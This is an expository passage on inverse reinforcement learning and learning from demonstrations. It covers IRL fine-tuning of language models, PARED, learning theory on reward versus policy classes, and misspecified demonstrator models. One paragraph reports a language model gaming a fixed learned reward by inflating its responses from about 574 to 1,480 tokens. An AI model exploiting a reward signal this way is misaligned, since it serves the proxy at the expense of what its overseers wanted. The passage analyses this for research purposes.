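With so many parameters, the demonstrations are unlikely to single out one reward function, but this does little harm for this task. The model has no discounting, and the outcome of every turn is certain. Potential shaping therefore adds the same amount, $h(\text{destination}) - h(\text{origin})$, to every route between any two places on the existing network, so the ranking of those routes stays the same. A claim about how much drivers dislike hills would need more justification.

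The team learned a reward instead of a policy mainly to save computation. A policy for route finding depends on the destination, so a full table of policies would need about 200 million times as many entries as a table of rewards. With a reward function, Google can score each stretch of road once, store the scores, and run a fast search for the best route for each request.

### Fine-tuning a language model is already maximum likelihood

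A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms of a decision process, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. After training on a huge collection of text, developers usually fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are prompts $x$ paired with good responses $y$. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_j \log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

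This is the log likelihood that behaviour cloning maximises. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that learning a reward from the same demonstrations has the same objective, with the added constraint that the policy must be the best one for some reward function. "Best" here takes into account a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which gives

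$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y')}}$$

If the reward can be any function, the constraint excludes no policy, because setting $r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ reproduces any policy $\pi$, including the fine-tuned one. Fitting the policy through a reward therefore can't improve the fit, and the method again reduces to cloning. (The papers write $1/\beta$ for the $\beta$ used here.)

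If learning a reward produces a better model, the improvement must come from a restriction on the reward, from samples or scores that fine-tuning doesn't use, or from differences in how the training runs. Zeng and colleagues argue that IRL generalises better because it recovers the aims behind the demonstrations. That may happen on new prompts, where a reward network and a policy network can extend the same data in different ways, but the improvement would then come from the restrictions built into the reward network.

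Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, give an example in which a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the only demonstration is the third response. Fine-tuning until the likelihood is maximized gives that response a probability of 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, its probability can't exceed $e^{\beta R}/(2 + e^{\beta R})$. With $\beta R = 2$ this is 79%, and the other two responses keep 11% each. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage of IRL, because the reference model may contain useful information about the other responses. But the benefit comes entirely from the limit $R$, and as $R$ grows the result approaches that of fine-tuning.

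Their practical algorithm also uses extra samples, which come from the current model. It repeatedly samples a response, raises the reward of the demonstration relative to that response, and trains the model on the updated reward. In experiments with models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, it beat ordinary fine-tuning in almost every case. The average score on one set of standard tests rose from 59.47% to 61.03%. The model's own responses show where it currently goes wrong, which fine-tuning doesn't measure, though they contain no further information about the demonstrator.

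Another method from the same year, described in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), needed no new responses. It rewrites an existing IRL algorithm as maximum likelihood plus a penalty on temporal differences. Here a temporal difference is the value of choosing a token minus the discounted value of the resulting text. This difference is the reward implied by the model's values, so the penalty acts as a soft restriction on the reward. Zeng and colleagues report that with this kind of training, the model's responses stayed diverse and it performed well on the tasks.

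Zeng and colleagues ran a more recent comparison, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had already fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. On 80 conversation questions, the model's average score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round of reward learning and to 6.60 after two. A related method called SPIN, which also contrasts demonstrations with the model's own responses but trains no separate reward model, reached 6.16 after one round and fell to 3.29 after the second. Both methods use the same kind of data, so differences in training can greatly affect the results.

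### Eight features of a response

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the reward much more tightly. Their method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A logistic classifier learns to tell demonstrations from responses by the model being trained. It uses the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 weights and a constant. If $D(x,y)$ is the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration, the reward is $\log D(x,y)$. PARED trains the language model on this reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, and refits the classifier to the model's latest responses during training.

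This fitting rule is adversarial. The classifier maximises the likelihood of the labels "demonstration" and "model", whereas maximum likelihood IRL maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations under a reward function, which would require a sum over every possible response. If PARED succeeded completely, the classifier could not distinguish the model's responses from the demonstrations, and every response would have the same reward, $\log 0.5$. The reward therefore describes how the model currently differs from the demonstrations and isn't a stable estimate of what the demonstrator wants.

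The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children, with a separate classifier for each audience. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, although the paper's title suggests that people did. Another language model compared each trained model's responses with those of the original model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, excluding ties.

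| Training | From the original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | n/a |
| Average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Here, each pair consisted of a demonstration and one of the model's own responses. PARED improved the fine-tuned model from 71.9% to 80.1% for the adult audience and from 85.8% to 91.5% for children.

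The helpfulness and harmlessness scores give PARED information that fine-tuning lacks, because they come from a 27-billion-parameter model. But training the fine-tuned model directly on the average of these scores made it worse, so the scores alone don't explain the gain, and the weights that PARED learned from the demonstrations evidently helped. However, when Wiliński and colleagues repeated the test on a different model, Gemma 3-4B, training directly on the scores did better, winning 75.9% of comparisons, while PARED after fine-tuning won 61.8%. The results also rely on a single judge, which may favour certain styles, and the reported margins of error don't cover variation between training runs.

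The learned reward was less useful for choosing among finished responses. GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the one with the highest reward beat a randomly chosen alternative 58.2% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 85.8%, because the model and opponent were different. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 responses were too similar for selection to make much difference.

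With so few features, it was easy to see how the reward could go wrong. The demonstrations tended to be longer than the original model's responses, so the first classifier gave length a positive weight. When Wiliński and colleagues kept that classifier fixed and trained the fine-tuned model on it, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier scored the model's responses as more like demonstrations than the actual demonstrations, and the win rate was 58.1%. Refitting the classifier during training kept responses at around 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate.

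Removing length from the features worked almost as well. With the other seven features, the fine-tuned model reached a win rate of 83.7% with a fixed classifier and 84.6% with refitting. Removing length also helped the model without fine-tuning, raising its win rate with refitting from 72.1% to 84.6%.

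## Restricting the demonstrator or restricting the reward

When a language model is trained through a reward, the reward network can represent only some reward functions, and the network that writes the answers can represent only some policies. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates these two restrictions and works out how much each one helps.

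They study questions with many correct answers, such as maths problems. Each demonstration pairs a random question $x$ with one answer $y$ from the demonstrator. The whole answer counts as a single action, so there is no planning. In the simplest version, the reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and an optimal demonstrator always answers correctly. The learner only has to give one correct answer to each new question.

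The policy-class assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known policy class $\Pi$, while the reward function can be anything. The reward-class assumption is that the reward function belongs to a known reward class $\mathcal{R}$, while the demonstrator can choose among answers in any way. For a maths exam, the first requires a model of how particular students write their solutions, and the second requires a model of what makes a solution correct.

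### Why a small reward class assumes less

If the demonstrator is optimal, any guarantee for small reward classes implies one for policy classes of the same size. Joshi and colleagues prove this by turning each policy in $\Pi$ into a reward function that is 1 for the answers the policy might give and 0 for all others. These functions form a class no larger than $\Pi$. A learner that scores well under the function built from the demonstrator's policy mostly gives answers the demonstrator might have given, all of which are correct.

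The reverse doesn't work, because a reward class with one member can have an infinite matching policy class. Suppose $\mathcal{R}$ contains one reward function, with 11 correct answers to every question. An optimal demonstrator can divide the probability among those 11 answers in any way, so describing the policy takes 10 numbers per question, or 10,000 numbers for 1,000 questions.

This comparison depends on the demonstrator being optimal. If the demonstrator sometimes gives wrong answers, the constructed reward function rewards those answers too, so a learner could score well under it by repeating them.

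### Maximum likelihood with a small policy class

Maximum likelihood works well if $\Pi$ is small and contains the demonstrator's policy. Joshi and colleagues adapt a proof by Foster, Block and Misra (2024), which measures how far the fitted policy $\hat\pi$ is from the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ by the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D^2 = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \left(\sqrt{\pi(y \mid x)} - \sqrt{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

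After $m$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D^2 \le \frac{6 \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

This limits the error rate when the demonstrator is optimal. An optimal demonstrator gives every wrong answer a probability of zero, so each wrong answer adds $(0 - \sqrt{\hat\pi(y \mid x)})^2 = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$ to the sum. The fitted policy's chance of a wrong answer therefore can't exceed $D^2$. With 1,000 policies in the class and 95% confidence, about 6,400 demonstrations guarantee an error rate of at most 1%. With a million policies, it takes about 10,500, because the required number depends on the class size only through its logarithm.

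If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the loss can be larger than the squared distance. For example, if a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and the demonstrator is right 50% of the time and the fitted policy 40%, the squared distance is only about 0.01 but accuracy has fallen by 0.1. In general, the loss relative to the demonstrator is at most the square root of the bound above, $\sqrt{6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/m}$. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one percentage point with 1,000 policies then takes about 640,000 demonstrations. For demonstrators who make few mistakes, Joshi and colleagues give a bound between the earlier one and its square root.

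### When the policy class is slightly wrong

These guarantees assume that $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy exactly, but a real network probably can't reproduce a person's writing exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximum likelihood can fail badly even when $\Pi$ contains a very good approximation, especially for long answers.

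Suppose the class has two policies, and answers are 500 tokens long. Policy A matches the demonstrator on 999 questions in 1,000, but on the remaining one it gives every token of the demonstrator's answer a tenth of the probability the demonstrator does. On every question, policy B has a 50% chance of answering like the demonstrator and otherwise writes nonsense. A is clearly better. But on its one bad question, A's log likelihood is $500 \ln 10 \approx 1{,}151$ below the demonstrator's, or an average of 1.15 per question. B gives each of the demonstrator's answers half the probability the demonstrator does, so it loses only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per question, and with enough data maximum likelihood selects B.

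Rohatgi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can choose a policy whose squared distance from the demonstrator's policy is larger than that of the best policy in the class by a factor proportional to the answer's length, $H$. If some policies give zero probability to actions the demonstrator takes, no finite factor bounds the increase. In the example, if A gave zero probability to a single token of the demonstrator's answer to its bad question, one demonstration of that question would rule A out. When the class contains the demonstrator's policy, the answer's length makes no difference.

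Their remedy is the $\rho$-estimator, a method from statistics that limits how much any one demonstration can count. It compares policies in pairs. If $x$ is the probability that one policy gives to a demonstrated answer, divided by the probability that its rival gives, then the first policy scores

$$\frac{\sqrt{x} - 1}{\sqrt{x} + 1}$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. The learner adds up the scores and picks the policy whose worst total against any rival is highest. Against B, policy A scores 0.17 on each of the 999 ordinary questions and about −1 on the other, for a total of about 170, so the learner picks A. In general, this method multiplies the best policy's squared distance by at most a constant, whatever the length.

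The method is hard to compute with a neural network because the learner has to search over policies and over rivals at the same time. It is practical for choosing among a few trained policies, so Rohatgi and colleagues suggest training several by maximum likelihood on separate parts of the data and using the $\rho$-estimator to choose between them. This makes an unlucky result less likely but doesn't remove the dependence on length.

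They also prove that any method that fits one token position at a time must incur a factor of order $H$ in the worst case. But the best policy's squared distance in their construction is only $2^{-H}$, so for a 100-token answer, even a hundred times that is negligible. The example with A and B is more worrying in practice, because the chosen policy writes nonsense half the time.

### Two ways for likelihood to fail with a small reward class

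Under the reward-class assumption, the learner still needs a demonstrator model to compute a likelihood. Joshi and colleagues show that two natural choices of model can each fail, even with an optimal demonstrator and only two reward functions.

One choice is to let the demonstrator have any distribution over the correct answers. Suppose an examiner uses one of two marking schemes for physics questions. Under the strict scheme, only answers in metric units are correct, while under the lenient one, answers in imperial units are correct too. The examiner uses the strict scheme, and the demonstrator always answers in metric units. The lenient scheme fits these demonstrations equally well, because a demonstrator who is allowed to use either system could still always choose metric.

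The most likely policy must therefore use metric units on the questions in the record, but it can do anything the lenient scheme permits on the rest. One such policy answers every new question in imperial units and gets them all wrong. If there are 100,000 equally common questions and 1,000 demonstrations, its accuracy is at most 1%. Another policy uses metric units throughout and is always right, but the two have the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood provides no basis for choosing the better one.

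The other choice is to assume that the demonstrator picks uniformly among the correct answers. Each reward function then corresponds to only one policy, so the policy class is as small as the reward class. But an optimal demonstrator may not choose uniformly, in which case the policy class is wrong.

Suppose there is one question with 20 possible answers. Under the true reward function 11 of them are correct, and under a rival reward function 10 are correct. The two sets share a single answer, and the demonstrator always gives that one. After $m$ demonstrations, the likelihoods are

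$$L(\text{true}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{11}\right)^m, \qquad L(\text{rival}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^m$$

After a single demonstration, the rival is already more likely, and after 100 it is about 14,000 times as likely. The learner then picks uniformly from the rival's 10 answers. Only the shared answer is correct, so the learner is right 10% of the time. With sets of 1,000 and 1,001 answers, it would be right 0.1% of the time.

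The uniform assumption lowers a reward function's likelihood for every answer it counts as correct but the demonstrator never gives. That is reasonable if the demonstrator varies their answers, but many people solve the same problem the same way each time. The Boltzmann model has the same flaw. It gives the shared answer probability $e^\beta/(10e^\beta + 10)$ under the rival and $e^\beta/(11e^\beta + 9)$ under the true reward function. The first is larger for any positive $\beta$, so maximum likelihood selects the rival here at every noise level the model allows.

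Behaviour cloning would have answered this question correctly every time. It fails in the units example, where most of the test questions are new.

### A learner that weights reward functions

Both examples have a safe choice, because metric units are correct under either marking scheme and the shared answer is correct under either reward function. A learner could therefore keep every reward function that fits the demonstrations so far and give the answer that is correct under the most of them.

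This majority rule does learn eventually, but it can be very slow. Suppose there are 101 marking schemes and 50 questions. The true scheme accepts only metric answers. Each of the other 100 schemes accepts imperial answers to every question and metric answers to all but one, and each question is the exception for two schemes. On the first question, an imperial answer is correct under 100 schemes and a metric one under 99, so the learner answers in imperial units and is wrong. The demonstrator's metric answer then rules out only two schemes. On the second question the count is 98 to 97, so the learner is wrong again, and this continues through all 50 questions. In general, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of reward functions.

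Joshi and colleagues fix this by giving each reward function a weight, which starts at 1. The score of an answer is the total weight of the reward functions under which it is correct. For each question, the learner does the following:

1. Give the answer $\hat y$ with the highest score.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer $y$.
3. Set a reward function's weight to zero if $y$ is wrong under it. Double the weight if $y$ is correct under it and $\hat y$ is wrong. Leave the weight alone if both are correct.

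The learner gets no feedback on whether its own answers are right. If the demonstrator is optimal and its reward function is in the class $\mathcal{R}$, the learner still makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, whatever the order of the questions.

To prove this, divide the total weight before an update into four parts. Let $a$ be the weight of the reward functions under which only $y$ is correct, $b$ the weight of those under which both answers are correct, $c$ the weight of those under which only $\hat y$ is correct, and $d$ the rest. The learner chose the answer with the highest score, so $b + c \ge a + b$, and hence $c \ge a$. The update doubles $a$, keeps $b$ and removes $c$ and $d$. The new total is therefore

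$$2a + b \;\le\; a + b + c \;\le\; a + b + c + d$$

So the total weight never rises above its starting value, $|\mathcal{R}|$. The demonstrator's answers are all correct under the true reward function, so that function never loses weight, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the total, so $2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|$ and $M \le \log_2|\mathcal{R}|$.

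With the 101 marking schemes, the limit is six mistakes, but the learner makes at most two. The first mistake doubles the true scheme's weight to 2, which makes the scores equal on the second question. If the learner gets a tied question wrong, the weight rises to 4, and metric answers score higher from then on.

The learner goes through the demonstrations once, saving a copy of its policy before each update. It then answers each new question with a saved copy picked at random. If the questions come independently from the same source, the average error rate is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|/m$. With 1,000 reward functions, about 1,000 demonstrations bring this bound down to 1%.

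The learner doesn't find out which reward function is true. In the 20-answer example, the learner and the demonstrator give the same answer, which is correct under both functions, so the learner is always right and both weights stay at 1. If that answer became unavailable, the learner would have no basis for choosing between the nine remaining answers in one set and the ten in the other. Joshi and colleagues accept this, and argue that recovering the reward function is harder than answering well.

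### Imperfect demonstrators and more than one answer

If the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, this learner would eventually eliminate the true reward function. Joshi and colleagues therefore also give a softer version, which lowers weights without setting them to zero. In the worst case, coming within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's accuracy takes on the order of $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations, compared with $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\epsilon$ for an optimal demonstrator. They note that a 2007 method by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire can also achieve the slower rate.

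Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that a learner restricted to one answer needs at least on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations, but that only on the order of $1/\epsilon$ are needed if the learner can give two or more answers and is scored by the reward of its best one.

Their explanation uses one question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The demonstrator answers correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + 2\epsilon$, which is 52% if $\epsilon = 0.01$. Guessing at random is right only 50% of the time, so a learner that may give only one answer has to work out which answer is more common. Doing so with 95% confidence takes about 1,700 demonstrations if $\epsilon = 0.01$ and about 170,000 if $\epsilon = 0.001$. A learner that may give two answers can give both and needs no demonstrations.

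Their algorithm also keeps a weight for each reward function, but chooses its $k$ answers one at a time. It picks each new answer to be correct under the largest total weight of reward functions, counting only those for which no earlier answer is correct. With rewards of 0 or 1, the algorithm then multiplies a reward function's weight by $1 + k/4$ if only the demonstrator succeeded under it, and by $3/4$ if only the learner did.

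Let $a$ be the total weight where only the demonstrator succeeded and $c$ the total weight where only the learner did. Each of the $k$ choices covers at least as much new weight as the demonstrator's answer would have, and Chakraborty and Ma use this to show that $c$ is at least $ka$. The update adds $ka/4$ to the total weight and removes $c/4$, so the total can't rise.

When $k \ge 2$, a reward function whose weight goes up once and down once ends with more weight than it started with (for $k=2$, $1.5 \times 0.75 = 1.125$). The limit on the total weight therefore restricts how far the learner can fall behind the demonstrator under any reward function. With 1,000 reward functions and two answers per question, the learner can never be more than 17 correct answers behind, no matter how long the record is. The argument fails for $k=1$ because $1.25 \times 0.75$ is less than 1.

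Allowing more than two answers helps further, but less dramatically. The number of demonstrations needed is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\log k} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

For a million reward functions, a loss of at most 1% and 95% confidence, the upper bound is about 7,000 demonstrations with two answers and 2,500 with sixteen. These figures assume that one fixed reward function judges the result. If the same policy has to match the demonstrator under every reward function in the class, perhaps because users have different standards, the benefit of more than two answers can disappear when $\epsilon$ is small, but the improvement from $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$ remains.

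How useful this is depends on who picks the best answer. A programmer can run two programs and keep the one that passes the tests. But a patient who receives two incompatible diagnoses, one of which is right, is hardly better off than before. The two-answer example gets its perfect score in the same way, by offering two incompatible answers, one of which is right. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much accuracy drops when an imperfect checker picks the answer.

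### Infinite classes and wrong classes

All these results count reward functions, but most practical reward classes have continuous parameters. Joshi and colleagues suggest counting the settings that a computer can store. A network with a billion 32-bit parameters defines at most $2^{32\text{ billion}}$ reward functions, so the weight-update learner would make at most 32 billion mistakes. This is finite but tells us very little. (Counting the policies of an equally large network makes the maximum likelihood guarantee just as weak.)

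*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) replaces $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ with a quantity that also works for infinite classes. This quantity is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force, defined using a tree of possible questions, answers and demonstrations. The paper proves that the best deterministic learner makes exactly that many mistakes in the worst case. The quantity is never above $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ and can be far lower. For example, it is zero for a class of any size in which every question has an answer that is correct under all the reward functions.

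But some simple infinite classes are impossible to learn from demonstrations. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* where every question has three possible answers. Under every reward function except one, answer 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the question. Under the exception, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 is always wrong. If the learner saw all the correct answers to a single question, it would know whether the exception is the true reward function. It could then answer every question correctly, with 2 if the exception is true and 1 if it isn't.

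A demonstrator who never gives answer 1 hides this information. If the exception is true, answer 1 is always wrong on a new question. If the exception is false, answer 2 or 3 may be wrong, because the pattern of 2s and 3s on earlier questions can't be used to predict the next one. More demonstrations don't help if most questions are new.

Hanneke and colleagues also work out exactly which classes are learnable when there are finitely many possible answers and at most $\ell$ of them are correct for any question. The overlap of a group of reward functions consists of the answers that are correct under all of them. A class is learnable from demonstrations if and only if the overlaps of all groups of up to $\ell + 1$ of its reward functions form a class that is learnable from complete lists of correct answers. A demonstrator who gives only answers from an overlap could have any of the reward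 functions in the group, so the learner has to find answers that are correct under all of them.

Even when an infinite class is learnable, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $1/\epsilon^\ell$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate and $\ell$ is the maximum number of correct answers per question. With $\ell = 3$, halving the error rate can take eight times as many demonstrations, compared with about twice as many for a finite class. Replacing continuous parameters with a huge finite list doesn't capture this difference.

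A reward class can also be wrong. Pour and colleagues give an example with one question, three possible answers and three reward functions, each of which makes a different pair of answers correct. The demonstrator gives each answer a third of the time. Any learner must give at least one answer, say answer 1, at least a third of the time. The correct answers could be 2 and 3 whenever the demonstrator gives either of them, and only 1 whenever the demonstrator gives 1. The reward function that makes 2 and 3 correct then matches the correct answers two thirds of the time, so its error rate is 1/3. The learner is wrong two thirds of the time when it gives answer 1 and one third of the time when it gives 2 or 3, so its error rate is at least 4/9.

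The gap of one ninth never closes, because the demonstrations would look the same if 2 or 3 were the answer to avoid. The gap shrinks towards zero if the learner finds out after each question whether its own answer was correct.

### The cost of computing it

The weight-update learner stores one weight for each reward function, so its memory and running time grow in proportion to $|\mathcal{R}|$. That is fine for 101 marking schemes but impossible for a neural network. The learner also has to find the highest-scoring answer among all possible answers, which is hard when an answer can be any page of text. Chakraborty and Ma's algorithm has the same two problems.

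Joshi and colleagues hope for approximations that find a reward function that separates the demonstrator's answers from the current policy's, improve the policy under that reward function, and then repeat both steps. The methods that train language models against their own responses already work roughly this way, but the proofs above don't cover them. Maximum likelihood fine-tuning has the practical advantage that developers can run it on very large models.

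It is also unclear which reward class to use. A pretrained language model is already a policy that writes well, but nobody has a comparable set of reward functions to start from. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to build a reward class from the model's existing knowledge.

### Whether the demonstrator's style matters

Matching a demonstrator's style can be impossible even when answering correctly is trivial. Joshi and colleagues show this with a reward function that counts every answer as correct, so a learner needs no demonstrations to get full marks. But if the demonstrator chooses between two answers separately for each question, no learner can predict the choices on questions it hasn't seen. They argue that most uses of language models resemble an exam, where any complete solution earns full marks regardless of wording. They also say that on disputed questions, a model should describe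 the uncertainty in its answer instead of reproducing how often people give each view.

This argument is convincing for proofs and programs that a computer can check, but less so for a letter of condolence, whose quality depends partly on tone. The reward function can include tone, but the reward class then has to cover many more possibilities, and describing good letters may be no simpler than describing how a particular person writes them. Copying also offers some protection if the reward class is wrong, because a demonstrator who always gives the same one of 11 supposedly correct answers may know that something is wrong with the other ten.

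For some purposes, the learner needs the frequencies themselves. A council deciding how much gravel to put on each of two paths has to know that walkers take the dry one 80% of the time. A policy that always recommends the better path would not provide that figure.

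## When the demonstrator model is wrong

Maximum likelihood returns a reward function even if the demonstrator doesn't follow the assumed model. When the policy class was slightly wrong, maximum likelihood selected a policy that wrote nonsense half the time. A wrong demonstrator model can cause similarly serious errors in an estimate of what someone wants.

### Where unlimited data lead

Let $\pi$ be the demonstrator's actual policy and $\pi_r$ the policy that the assumed model derives from a candidate reward function $r$. With unlimited data, the most likely candidate is the one that minimises

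$$D(r) = \sum_s \mu(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_r(a \mid s)}$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the share of recorded steps that start in state $s$. This quantity is the relative entropy, or KL divergence, between the actual and predicted behaviour. It equals the average log likelihood with its sign reversed, plus a term that doesn't depend on $r$. It is zero if the two policies agree in every visited state, and positive otherwise. If the model is right, the demonstrator's own reward function brings $D$ to zero. If the model is wrong, some other reward function may fit better, and more data only make the learner more certain of it.

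When no candidate reward function fits the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, the estimate depends on how often each situation appears in the record. Suppose a walk passes two gates, each with a dry path and a muddy one. The mud is one metre long at the first gate and three metres long at the second. The walker takes the dry path 80% of the time at both, because any amount of mud dirties his boots. The learner assumes softmax with $\beta = 1$ and a fixed penalty per metre of mud. If both gates appear equally often in the record, the best-fitting penalty is 0.585, which predicts that he takes the dry path 64% of the time at the first gate and 85% at the second. If nine tenths of the record comes from the first gate, the best-fitting penalty rises to 1.08, even though the walker behaves the same way at each gate as before.

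The problem here is that the reward class is too small. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (September 2025) distinguishes statistical misspecification, where the learner's functions can't represent what they need to, from behavioural misspecification, where the demonstrator doesn't choose the way the model assumes. A larger class fixes statistical misspecification. For example, giving each muddy path its own reward brings $D$ to zero for this walker.

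A larger reward class doesn't fix behavioural error and can hide it, because an unrestricted learner can always choose the log-policy reward, which fits perfectly. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrator model is right. The paper's error bounds cover only statistical error, and it says the recovered reward may not be the demonstrator's own if the model is wrong.

### A wrong discount factor

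Suppose a person with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$ chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.5 one step later. The delayed reward is worth $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$ now, so the gap in value is 0.25 and the person takes the immediate reward 56% of the time.

A learner knows that the immediate reward is 1 but assumes that $\gamma = 0.9$. To explain the same choices, it needs a delayed reward $x$ with

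$$1 - 0.9x = 0.25, \qquad x \approx 0.83$$

The learner infers that the person likes the delayed reward less than the immediate one, when the person likes it more and only dislikes waiting. If both were available immediately, the person would pick the larger one 62% of the time, but the learner predicts 46%. The learner already fits the original choices perfectly, so more choices of the same kind can't correct the error.

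If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, its error in estimating a reward grows with the delay before that reward. Its estimate of a reward $t$ steps away is the real reward multiplied by the ratio of the true discount factor to the assumed one, raised to the power $t$. With a true value of 0.9 and an assumed value of 0.95, a reward 20 steps away appears to be about a third of its real size.

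More varied choices could expose the mistake. If the person also chose between 1 now and the same 1.5 after two steps, the learner would need a delayed reward of 0.46 instead of 0.83 to explain those choices. If the learner must use one reward for the same prize, no value would fit both sets of choices.

### Missing information and long-term plans

In 2017, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans pointed out that errors can also come from information the learner lacks and from plans that take a long time to pay off.

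Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane on four evenings in ten. The driver hears about it on the radio and takes the lane whenever it is open. A learner that doesn't know about the radio sees the driver take the lane 60% of the time and always get home that way. With $\beta = 1$, it infers that the lane's reward is higher by 0.41. If the council then keeps the lane clear, the driver will take it every evening. The learner will still predict 60%, because it has no information about the blockages.

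A learner can infer the wrong reward when the recordings are shorter than the demonstrator's plans. A student who studies every evening for an exam in a month's time may dislike studying, but a week of recordings shows the studying without the exam. The simplest explanation is that the student enjoys studying. Even a learner that knows about the exam needs an accurate discount factor. Passing an exam 30 evenings away, with a reward of 100, is worth 21 today to someone with $\gamma = 0.95$ but only 4 to someone with $\gamma = 0.9$. A learner that wrongly assumes 0.9 will underestimate how much the exam motivates the student, and may infer that the student likes the work.

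### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes in the demonstrator model leave the inferred reward usable. Suppose the learner assumes a model $f$, but the behaviour comes from a different model $g$. If the true reward function is $r^*$, the learner observes the policy $g(r^*)$ and, with unlimited data, settles on some $\hat r$ for which $f(\hat r) = g(r^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if the following conditions hold:

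1. Whenever $f(r_1) = g(r_2)$, the reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equivalent.
2. Whenever $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$, they are equivalent too.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can also produce.
4. $f$ and $g$ are not the same model.

The first condition guarantees that the learner infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. The second requires the learner to succeed when its model is right, which rules out cases where it succeeds only because $g$ happens to avoid behaviour that is ambiguous under $f$. Without the third, the learner might observe behaviour that is impossible under its model.

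"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same optimal policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters to anyone who has to choose between imperfect policies. Skalse and Abate find exactly which errors each model tolerates:

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
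| Boltzmann with ordinary values | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most probable | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Softmax with soft values | Includes a wrong $\beta$, but the full set has no simple description | A wrong $\beta$ |

A walker might choose the worse path by mistake one time in ten, however much better the other path is. The dry path is better than the muddy one by 5 at one gate and by 0.1 at the next. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ infers an advantage of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ at both gates. It correctly concludes that the dry path is better at each gate. But because the two estimates are equal, they would not help a farmer who could afford to lay boards at only one gate decide which to choose.

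A learner that assumes ordinary values when the demonstrator uses soft ones can be wrong even about which choice is best. In the earlier fork, with one path on the left and three on the right, the left path might have a reward of 0.5 and the others 0. A walker with soft values and $\beta = 1$ goes right 65% of the time, because there are more paths there. A learner that assumes ordinary values concludes that the right-hand paths are better by 0.60.

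A wrong $\beta$ only rescales the estimated rewards, which is harmless unless the learner combines them with a reward on a fixed scale. For the walker who would pay £1 to avoid the mud, $\beta$ was 1.386 per pound. A learner that assumes 2 per pound estimates that he would pay only 69p. If the farmer charges 80p for the dry path, the learner will wrongly advise the walker to cross the mud.

### Loans and slippery floors

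No such protection exists for a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that none of these models is robust to either, even if the only requirement is to get the optimal policies right. The proof covers any model that is unaffected by potential shaping, so it should also apply to most new models with ordinary discounting. (A wrong discount factor does no harm if actions never affect what happens next.)

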